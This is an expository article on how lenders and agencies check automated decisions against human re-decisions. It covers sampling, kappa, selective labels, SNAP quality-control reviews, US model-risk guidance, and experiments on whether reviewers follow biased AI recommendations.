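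Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics' own study had tested independence. A NASA-led group tested independence on 20 programs and also rejected it. The reply is convincing on that point, but Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied, and their result doesn't predict how many errors a loan officer and a credit model will share. They also found that programs could fail together because of faults that seemed unrelated. Similarly, an officer who misreads a bank statement and software that ignores bonus payments could both wrongly refuse the same applicant.

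Engineers can sometimes avoid deciding which result is right by choosing a safe response to any disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A lender has no such safe response, because refusing every disputed application harms people who could have repaid, and approving them all means making some loans that borrowers can't afford.

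According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one. A lender might similarly consider replacing the officer with a second model, but the evidence suggests that the two models' errors would not be independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

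Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

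A person is probably a more independent check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Neither figure measures how often a lender's officers share its software's errors, which the lender needs to know. The overlap could be large if the software learned from those officers' past decisions.

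A wrong input, like the €1,900 income, can lead the machine and the reviewer to the same error, and an adjudicator who reads the same file will repeat it. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 files contain an income wrong enough to change the result. These errors add to those in the table, and in nearly all of them the machine and the reviewer agree. The lender's 2% is then only the rate of decisions that are wrong given what the file says, and the share of applicants who get the wrong decision is closer to 3%.

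### How many cases to check

A lender won't re-decide 10,000 applications every day, so it has to choose a sample. The right sample size depends on whether the lender wants to find out if errors exist or measure how common they are.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no error is 0.99 to the power n. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the lender needs a random sample of 299 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. At 50 files a day, as in the earlier example, that takes six days. A single day's files would have about a 40% chance of containing an error. If the lender checks 299 files and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

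Measuring the rate takes more files. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the lender needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

To halve the margin to half a point, it needs four times as many, or about 3,012.

The sample sizes of 299 and 753 are correct only if the reviewer catches every error and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, the lender needs 598 files instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem, because an officer who errs 5% of the time will produce about 15 of them in 299 files, against about three real errors. In the sample of 753, the same officer would disagree with the software on about 6.8% of files, give or take 1.8 points. If the lender reported this as the software's error rate, even the low end of the range would be well above the true 2%. A larger sample would narrow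 the range without bringing it closer to 2%. The FDA likewise notes that adding subjects to a medical study does nothing to reduce bias.

The lender can use its reviewers' time better with stratified sampling, which means dividing the applications into groups and sampling randomly from each. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have repayments close to the 35% limit, and the software errs on 11% of these and on 1% of the other 9,000. That is still 200 errors in all. A simple random sample of 753 would contain about 75 files near the limit, so the lender could estimate their error rate only to within seven percentage points. If it draws half of its sample from the files near the limit, it can estimate their rate to within about three points, and its overall estimate stays accurate to within one point. To get that overall estimate, it must weight the two groups' error rates by the groups'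 true sizes, 10% and 90%.

Stratified sampling can also help find shared errors. The FDA suggests applying the reference standard to every case in which two tests disagree and to a random sample of those in which they agree. In the example with 100 shared errors, the lender would adjudicate all 500 disagreements and, say, 300 of the 9,500 agreements. It would expect to find 100 software errors among the disagreements and about three among the sampled agreements. Each sampled agreement represents about 32 agreements, so those three imply roughly 100 shared errors. The estimated total is therefore about 200 errors in 10,000 files, or 2%. An analyst who pooled the results without weighting them would count 103 errors in 800 files and report an error rate of 13%.

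The estimate of hidden errors is rough because it depends on a small count. Still, the 300 extra files are worth checking. If 100 shared errors exist, there is only about a 4% chance that the sample contains none of them. With 10 shared errors, that chance is 72%. The FDA warns against retesting only the disagreements and correcting the results, because this would leave every shared error in place.

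### Kappa, and estimates without an answer key

Some institutions summarise a comparison with Cohen's kappa, a score that discounts the agreement two deciders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose the software and the officers each refuse 40% of applicants. If each chose whom to refuse at random, they would agree in 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. They actually agree in 93.2%, so kappa is 0.86, which most people would consider high.

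Now suppose that the software and the officer each refuse only 5% of applicants and still disagree on 680, split evenly between the two directions. Chance agreement rises to 90.5%, and kappa drops to 0.28. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because each side refuses 500 people but they refuse the same person in only 160 cases. The officer would therefore confirm only 32% of the software's refusals, which the overall agreement of 93.2% doesn't show. For this reason, the FDA discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and recommends publishing the full table with separate agreement rates for positive and negative results.

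Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and disagreements fall from 680 to 500 because the officers repeat half of the software's errors, kappa rises from 0.86 to 0.90, even though the officers now catch fewer of those errors.

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate both sides' error rates without knowing the right answer in any single case. They considered two medical tests given to the same people. The results fall into four groups: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. Because the four shares add up to 100%, they supply only three independent numbers. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are each test's false positive rate, each test's false negative rate and the share of people who have the disease.

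A second population with a different disease prevalence provides three more numbers. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the only new unknown is the second population's prevalence. The six numbers are then enough to solve for the six unknowns.

Hui and Walter tried this method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results for 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates were close to those in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, where the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

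A lender could try the same method with first-time and returning customers, if it should refuse a larger share of one group than of the other. The software would have to be equally accurate on both groups, which is doubtful when it has much less data on first-time customers. Among cases with the same correct answer, the officer's errors would also have to be independent of the software's. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. An officer and software that use the same file are less independent. If they make the same errors, the method counts many of those errors as correct answers and overestimates the accuracy of both.

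With six numbers and six unknowns, the lender has no spare data to test these assumptions. A second officer would let the lender use one population instead of two, but the officers could make the same mistakes as each other as well as the same mistakes as the software. The FDA is wary of such models because different ones can fit the same data equally well and still produce very different error rates. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions. For most lenders, adjudicating a few hundred cases where the officer and the software agreed is probably a safer way to learn about shared errors.

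### The loans nobody made

When a decision follows a fixed rule such as the 35% limit, an adjudicator with the right documents can establish the correct result. Much credit software instead predicts whether the applicant will repay. The lender can check that prediction only against later repayment, which it never sees for the people it refused. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

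D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a problem he encountered as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. When a model would have refused a loan that the company's loan officers had approved, he could check whether the borrower repaid. But he had no repayment record to check when the model would have approved a loan that the officers had refused, because the loan was never made.

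The same thing happens when the software makes the live decisions and an officer re-decides them in parallel. Suppose the 680 disagreements split evenly. In 340 cases the software approved and the officer would have refused, and the lender can settle these by waiting to see who repays. In the other 340, the software refused and the officer would have approved. If all of those applicants would have repaid, these cases alone make the officers' error rate across all 10,000 applications 3.4 points lower than the software's. If none would have repaid, they make it 3.4 points higher. The lender can't narrow this range with repayment records, because these applicants never received loans.

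These are also the cases that matter most to applicants. D'Amour notes that wrongly approving a loan mainly costs the lender, which sees the loss in its accounts, while wrongly refusing one mainly harms the applicant and leaves no record. A lender that judges its software by repayment alone will therefore miss the errors that harm the people it turned away.

Lenders rarely find out how refused applicants would have behaved, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an exception. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of 39,579 loans accepted normally. Monedo's usual screening therefore reduced its share of bad loans.

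Not all of the refusals were correct, though. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If 66% of all applicants and 39% of accepted ones would default, then between 16% and 27% of the refused applicants would have repaid. This estimate is rough because the two default rates come from different samples, but it suggests that Monedo turned away many good borrowers.

Testing software only on accepted borrowers also makes it look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender that did this would have expected about 1.4% of its approved loans to go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. On the Monedo data, they cut the typical error in the predicted bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3 by filling in refused applicants' outcomes from estimated probabilities. Using inferred outcomes to train the software helped less. Their best method reduced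 the bad rate among approved loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter gave the worst results of any method they compared, so a lender shouldn't assume its past refusals were right.

Statistical corrections for the missing outcomes also need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if past decisions depended on nothing beyond the recorded data and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. An officer who relied on an unrecorded telephone call breaks the first condition. The lender's 35% limit breaks the second, because nobody above the limit ever gets a loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker had no hidden information.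 It proposes using consistent expert judgements to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If officers almost always refuse a certain kind of file, for example, the lender could treat those applicants as likely defaulters. But the officers may all share the same misconception, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, and the lender would then build it into the software.

Random approvals are the most direct solution, but they are expensive when two thirds of the loans default. A lender can learn something with less risk by randomly assigning applicants to two live procedures. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure the difference between the procedures even though the refused applicants' outcomes remain unknown. Suppose software alone handles 5,000 applicants and approves 3,000, of whom 150 default. Officers working with the software handle another 5,000 and approve 3,100, of whom 150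 also default. Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers approved 100 more people who repaid, so they must have wrongly refused about 100 fewer. The lender still wouldn't know how many applicants each procedure wrongly refused, or who they were.

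## How institutions run the comparison on real cases

The disagreement rate between a person and a machine is misleading if the person sees the machine's answer or if someone swaps a difficult case for an easier one. One of the best documented procedures for avoiding these problems comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who gets benefits and how much, and every month other state officials investigate a sample of those decisions.

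### From a saved file to a decision about the system

The hypothetical lender starts by saving the inputs, the policy version and the model version when the software makes each decision. Saving every file costs more than saving only those it plans to check, but it is safer because the lender will need the files of everyone affected if it later discovers a fault.

Next, the lender draws the sample. To get 50 files out of 10,000, it can pick a random number between 1 and 200, say 137, and take that application and every 200th one after it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, generally recommends this method to states because it is easy to run and the sample follows rises and falls in the caseload. Under the *Sampling* provisions of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a state may not replace a household once the sampling procedure has picked it. The lender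 needs the same rule, because files with a missing statement or an illegible payslip may well be the ones the software gets wrong.

The lender then hides the software's result, along with any score, reason code or folder name that could reveal it. The files also need to include approvals, because an officer who receives only refusals knows what the software decided in every case.

The officer who decides the case should have had no earlier involvement in it. The eCFR's *Performance Reporting System* rules require SNAP reviewers to disqualify themselves if they took part in the decision, discussed the case with staff who did, or know the people involved.

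The officer records her own decision, the figures she used and her reasons before she sees the software's result. The reasons can reveal an error even when the two decisions match. Suppose the software refuses an applicant because it calculates repayments at 42% of income, while the officer calculates 28% but refuses because the identity document has expired. The lender would log an agreement, even though at least one of the two percentages is wrong. The officer should also be able to record that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. If she has to guess, her guesses will affect the disagreement rate.

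Comparing yes/no decisions is straightforward, but amounts need a tolerance. If the software sets a credit limit of €5,000 and the officer sets one of €5,040, few lenders would care. USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025* (2024) puts SNAP's threshold at $57 a month, and errors up to that amount don't count towards the error rate. The lender should fix its tolerance before the comparison, because it could otherwise improve its results by widening the tolerance.

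A third person then adjudicates the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. Someone must then classify the cause of each error. Under the eCFR's *Review of active cases* rules, a SNAP reviewer records whether the agency or the household caused each discrepancy. A lender would also need categories such as software fault, officer error and ambiguous policy. If two careful officers read the same rule differently, someone must rewrite the rule before retraining or new code will help.

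The lender must also correct the outcome for affected applicants. In SNAP, households pay back overpayments and states reimburse underpayments, according to a USDA factsheet. When a reviewer finds a wrong denial, the corrections listed in the eCFR include recalculating the benefit and restoring what the household lost. Each file the lender samples represents 200 applications, so a fault in one file may have affected many more people. The lender can search its saved files for the same pattern and correct those cases too.

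The last step is to decide whether to stop or change the system, and the lender should set the threshold for this before it sees any results. At 50 files a day, it checks 1,000 files in 20 working days. Suppose it pauses the software if 30 or more of them turn out to be wrong after adjudication. If the software's true error rate were 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one such period in 50, and if the rate were 4%, the software would reach the threshold in about 19 periods in 20. Some faults, such as using last year's limit, are serious enough that the lender can stop the software after finding them in a single file.

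### Four uses of the same procedure

The steps change according to why the lender is making the comparison.

| Use | Cases checked | Whose decision takes effect | What the lender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before launch | New applications over several weeks | The officer's | Evidence on whether the software is ready |
| Continuing random sample | A random share of each day's files | The software's | An estimate of the error rate |
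| Review triggered by a rule | Files with low confidence or conflicting data | Usually the officer's | Corrections in doubtful cases |
| Re-decision after a malfunction | Every file from the faulty period | The software's, until someone corrects it | Corrections for everyone affected |

A trial before launch is the safest of these for applicants, because the software's mistakes have no effect on them. It is also the easiest to run blind, since the software can write its results to a log that the officers can't open. But a trial of a few weeks may miss rare faults, and it can't show how applicants will behave once they learn which answers get a loan approved. The continuing random sample detects such changes in behavior, but by then the software's errors affect applicants.

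Triggered review works only when there is some sign that the software might be wrong. The file with the mistyped income shows no such sign, because 42% is well above the 35% limit. A lender can estimate how many errors its trigger misses by also reviewing a random sample of the files that weren't flagged. Suppose the trigger sends 500 of a day's 10,000 files to officers, who find 60 errors. If the sample puts the error rate among the other 9,500 files at 1.5%, those files contain about 140 more errors. The trigger therefore catches only 30% of all errors, even though officers find errors in 12% of the files they receive.

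After a malfunction, an institution needs to review every affected case, not just a sample, because each person needs a correct decision. The Hungarian central bank expects banks to have procedures for such reviews, and Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that its software had made. A lender first has to establish when the fault began, which it can do by checking files from before the suspected start and moving further back until the errors stop. If an import routine garbled the saved inputs, the lender should keep the garbled version as evidence and fetch the original data from its source. The officers reviewing the cases still shouldn't see the old result.

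### How SNAP reviewers decide a case again

SNAP paid $95.7 billion in benefits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026). Its quality control programme has existed in some form since at least 1979. Under the eCFR's *Scope and purpose* provisions, states draw separate samples of households that receive benefits and of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. The second sample can reveal people who should have received benefits but didn't.

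The original SNAP decisions aren't fully automated. Eligibility workers make them under heavy workloads and strict deadlines, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) from APHSA, the association that represents state and local human services agencies. Computer systems cause some errors, but SNAP's figures can't show how often software would err without a worker. The figures are more useful as evidence of what it takes to check decisions properly on a large scale.

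A state with at least 60,000 participating households must review at least 2,400 paid cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. A state with at least 5,000 denials and closures a month must review at least 800 of them a year, or 680 if it makes the same promise. States review about a twelfth of the sample each month.

The reviewer begins with the household's case record, including the application and the worksheet behind the original decision. She then interviews a member of the household face to face and goes through its documents. When those aren't adequate, she has to get verification from someone else, such as a bank or an employer's payroll office. If the sources conflict, she must contact the household again where she can, decide which information is correct and document how she decided. Finally, she compares the benefit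 the household should have received with the one the agency authorised.

SNAP reviewers are independent of the original staff but can see their decision. A reviewer who sees on the worksheet that the original worker counted $1,200 in wages may be inclined to accept that figure. But she has to verify each part of the case, which limits this tendency because she must find support for the $1,200. A lender whose officers only read the file lacks this protection, so hiding the original result from them is more important.

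Some households drop out of the sample because they have moved and the reviewer can't find them, or because they refuse to cooperate. The sample also leaves out households under investigation for intentionally breaking the rules and those still receiving benefits while they appeal against a cut. These cases may well have unusual error rates, so the published rate doesn't quite describe the whole programme.

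### Checking the reviewers

USDA then checks the states' reviews. Under the standard targets in the eCFR's *Federal monitoring* rules, it re-reviews up to 400 of a state's paid cases and up to 160 of its denials and closures. A state that disagrees with the federal finding on a paid case or a denial has 20 days to ask for arbitration. The arbitrator, who can't be directly involved in the federal checks, has another 20 days to decide.

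USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that USDA combines the state and federal findings by regression. Suppose state reviewers find payment errors of 6.0% across their full sample. In the 400 of those cases that USDA re-reviews, the state reviewers had found 5.5% and the federal reviewers find 7.0%. By the state's count, the subsample happened to have an error rate half a point below the full sample's, so the simplest version of the calculation adds half a point to the federal figure, giving 7.5%. The state's larger sample reduces the effect of chance, and the federal reviews correct for the state's leniency.

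In the 2023 fiscal year, states reported an average payment error rate of 11.02%, and the official rate after federal reviews was 11.68%, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). On about $90 billion in benefits, the difference was roughly $600 million. New Jersey's rate rose from 29.10% to 35.70% after the reviews, while Kentucky's stayed at 7.27% and Georgia's fell slightly.

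States have a financial reason to find few errors, because USDA can penalise those with persistently high rates. For 2023, it assessed liabilities of $102 million against seven states. A second review is therefore sensible, but it didn't always work well enough. In 2014, USDA found problems with data quality, and it suspended error rates for the next two fiscal years while it examined the states' systems. The official national rate was 3.66% in 2014 and 6.30% in 2017, when reporting resumed. Florida's rose from 0.42% to 6.42%. A jump that large suggests that at least some of the earlier reviews had missed errors, although payments may also have become less accurate.

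The rules now also cover outside consultants. If a state discusses a sampled case with a contractor, it must record the discussion in the file. Before a conversation, it must also give USDA 24 hours' notice and a chance to take part. A lender has a similar but smaller problem if the manager responsible for the software also supervises the people who check it.

Federal reviewers work mainly from the household's records and the state's review file, although they may call or visit people. If a household has income that the state's reviewer missed, the federal reviewer may easily miss it too. The official rate therefore reflects some shared errors, like those two people would make when reading the same loan file.

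### Error rates and their causes

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total paid. If an agency pays out $2,000 and gives one household $100 too much and another $100 too little, its rate is 10%, even though the errors cancel out in its budget. The official national rate fell from 11.68% in 2023 to 10.93% in 2024 (USDA, 2025) and 10.62% in 2025 (USDA, 2026). Overpayments made up about six-sevenths of the total error in 2023.

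The result for denials looks far worse. In 2023, USDA found an error in 44.52% of cases in which a state had denied, suspended or ended benefits, up from 34.01% in 2019. This figure combines wrong decisions with breaches of federal procedure, so many of these households may not have been entitled to benefits. It still deserves more attention than it gets, because USDA's penalty formula uses only the payment error rate. A state that demands more proof from applicants could reduce its payment errors, and so its risk of a penalty, while wrongly turning away more people.

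APHSA attributes most payment errors to complicated eligibility and reporting rules. For example, a household may not know that it has to report a temporary rise in income. Georgia's errors came partly from inaccurately reported wages and household income and from incomplete periodic reports, the forms that households file to keep their benefits, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025). If a form lacks a single tick, the whole benefit counts as an error, even if the amount was right.

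Reviewers can find some of these causes only by investigating outside the file. A reviewer who repeated the decision from the same inputs would find Georgia's missing tick, because the form is in the record, and would also find that an agency worker had applied the wrong deduction. But the reviewer wouldn't find an unreported job or a son who moved out in March, because the file still contains the old wages and the old household. SNAP reviewers can find these by asking the family and checking with the employer. The loan applicant's income of €1,900 is the same kind of error, and one telephone call to her employer would probably correct it.

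A reviewer who investigates a case may learn things that nobody could have known when the agency decided it, and the rules only partly correct for this. Reviewers disregard changes that the household didn't have to report and most errors that result from a new rule in its first 120 days. They also disregard a discrepancy if the agency correctly used information from a suitable federal source and that information turned out to be wrong. A lender could similarly keep separate counts of applicants who got the wrong result and cases where the software or staff mishandled the available information.

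### What the states object to

APHSA complains that reviewers have far more time and evidence than the workers they check, and that a case can be correct when a worker approves it but count as an error months later. This is a fair objection to judging individual workers by the error rate, but a weaker one to using the rate to measure whether households got the right amount, since a quick second review would miss much of what the first one missed. APHSA's members also have money at stake, so its criticisms call for some caution.

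The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* reports that states also doubt whether a sample of about 1,000 cases can represent their whole caseload. A random sample of that size is enough for a rough estimate. If the rate counted only the share of cases that were wrong, and 6% were wrong, a sample of 1,020 would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, however many households the state served. A state could also review 2,400 cases, which would reduce the margin to just under one point before the federal re-review. The official rate would gain less precision, because the federal subsample in a large state stays at 400.

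The objection is much stronger when a lot of money depends on a small difference. Under a 2025 law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their SNAP benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. For a state that distributes $1 billion a year, going from 5.9% to 6.0% would cost $50 million, although a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish the two. USDA's older penalties make some allowance for this by requiring a 95% statistical probability, for at least two years in a row, that the state's rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. USDA's announcement of the new cost share includes no similar margin.

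NGA also reports that federal rules keep a state's quality control staff apart from the policy staff who could fix the problems, and that federal findings arrive after the state has finished its own work. The separation protects the reviewers from pressure but slows corrections. A lender can avoid most of this conflict by keeping its reviewers separate until they record their decisions, then giving the adjudicated results to the engineers immediately.

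SNAP at least requires states to act on the findings. Those with error rates at or above 6% must submit a plan that addresses the causes. *Improper Payments* (2024), a report from GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, calls these plans key tools for dealing with root causes. Even so, finding errors has not been enough to prevent them, since the national rate has stayed above 10% for four reported years.

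### What US bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors have focused on testing whole models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017. All three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model predicts that 4% of approved borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank should find out why and perhaps rebuild the model. Supervisors also suggest benchmarking the model against others and monitoring its performance as customers and markets change. They expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough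 to get the model changed.

SR 26-2 leaves it to the bank whether to have a loan officer decide individual applications again. A bank could reasonably include this manual comparison in its validation work, because outcomes analysis can't cover the people the bank refused.

The guidance also covers less software than before. It applies to complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory and excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. It would cover a statistical model that predicts default, but not the hypothetical lender's 35% limit. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, as "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other kinds of AI.

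This boundary could be awkward in practice. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from a consultancy that sells advice on such models, points out that agentic systems often have traditional models inside them. Suppose an AI agent reads an applicant's payslip, enters her income, obtains a credit score and drafts the refusal. SR 26-2 would cover the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent reads €2,900 as €1,900, validating the scoring model won't reveal the mistake, but comparing the agent's reading with a person's reading of the same payslip would.

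Despite the exclusion, supervisors expect banks to manage the risk of such tools and to use their general governance to determine the controls. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also plan to ask for public information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the newer SR 26-2 sets no interval. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. The agencies can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

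The two commentaries differ on software that banks buy from vendors. CRA thinks the new guidance is more demanding because banks must understand how a vendor's model works, while Sullivan & Cromwell describes a less demanding approach. The law firm's reading fits the text better, since SR 26-2 presents understanding the model as sound practice and sets no enforceable standard. SR 26-2 also no longer explicitly calls for contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. A bank that relies on a vendor's credit model would still be unwise to go without a manual fallback.

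Other countries define a model differently. CRA reports that Canada's supervisor treats almost any algorithm, including AI, that turns data into an output as a model. Under that definition, even the 35% limit would probably count.

Published examples of parallel manual processing by banks or insurers are scarce. The lending studies by D'Amour and by Kozodoi and colleagues compared predictions or past decisions with repayment, and neither had officers decide a random sample of live automated cases without seeing the system's decisions. Some firms may well do this privately, but they have little reason to publish the results, since a high disagreement rate could attract complaints and lawsuits even if most of the errors were the officers'.

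## Experiments on how well people review automated decisions

Banks and insurers have published few comparisons, so much of the evidence on how often reviewers are right comes from experiments. The results for people who review a machine's recommendation are mostly discouraging, and people who decide without one don't always do better.

### Deciding without a machine

An officer's decision is a useful check only if other officers would decide the same file the same way. A firm can test this with a noise audit, in which several employees independently decide the same cases. Suppose the hypothetical lender gives the same 200 files to two officers and they reach different results on 30. If the decision is yes or no, one officer must be wrong on each of those 30 files, so the lender has found 30 human errors without using the software.

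A large European experiment suggests that a reviewer's background can affect the result. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received 100 points, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300. The applicant could then send back any amount. For the hiring task, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

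In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources (HR) each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one person from each pair. They knew only each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, which gave the professionals a reason to choose carefully.

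Of these professionals, 460 worked without machine advice. The applicants picked by the bankers repaid 109.1 points on average, and those picked by the HR staff solved 59.1 sums. Neither result was significantly better than choosing at random. The professionals were also less likely to choose someone from the other country. An Italian and a German reviewer would therefore tend to disagree about the same pair, which is the kind of inconsistency a noise audit would detect.

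Every borrower in the game had enough points to repay, so repayment depended on generosity, which is hard to guess from someone's age and income. Real files contain debts and bank statements, and officers have a written policy to apply, so the result doesn't mean that they decide real applications at random. The experiment shows that a lender shouldn't assume its officers' judgement is accurate just because they are experienced, but it can't show how often an officer would misapply a 35% limit.

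### With the recommendation on the screen

The other 951 professionals saw recommendations from one of two models. The "generic" model used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Both gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

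The professionals followed the two models equally often. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean that people obeyed the models. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible gap, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

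*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice. It is the opposite of automation bias, and it cost the participants money.

| Task and advice | Average result of applicants the professionals chose | Average result of applicants the model recommended |
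|---|---|---|
| Lending, no advice | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair model | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Lending, generic model | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Hiring, no advice | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, fair model | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic model | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |

The models' real advantage was probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers trained them on the same 528 people the professionals later chose from and kept no separate group for testing. A model usually performs better on people in its training data than on new ones.

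The professionals mostly disregarded the advice, but it still changed who benefited. Without advice, they favoured women overall. With the fair model, that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. A small influence can do this because it always pushes in the same direction. If a model shifts five decisions in every hundred towards men, those shifts add up, whereas an officer's careless mistakes hurt some men and some women, so much of their effect cancels out in the totals.

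The experiment can't distinguish people who didn't notice the bias from people who accepted it. The researchers had told participants about the bias, and following the generic model would have paid more because it picked better performers. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and none expressed willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A lender that asks its reviewers to watch for discrimination but rewards them only for profitable loans could well get the same result.

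Participants in an American experiment seem to have followed automated advice more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first of four trials. In the later trials, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, and their choices tended to mirror any bias.

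The difference between the two studies may come partly from the task. When four candidates are equally good, following a biased recommendation seems to have no downside. The European professionals had definite preferences about income and education to weigh against the machine's advice. The American researchers also simulated the AI, which let them control how biased it was but doesn't show how people would respond to a real hiring system. Because the unaided trial came first, practice or tiredness could also explain some of the change.

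Earlier research had raised doubts about human reviewers. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment where participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite Green and Chen's 2019 work as part of the evidence that overseers can add their own inaccuracies and biases. They also describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the system together can outperform either alone. The European professionals did not meet the last standard, since they would have earned more by following the model every time.

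People do sometimes catch automated errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and that millions of users have spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. In both cases, people could probably use information that the software lacked. A loan officer has this advantage only if they can go beyond the software's inputs, for example by telephoning the applicant.

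### Deciding before or after seeing the result

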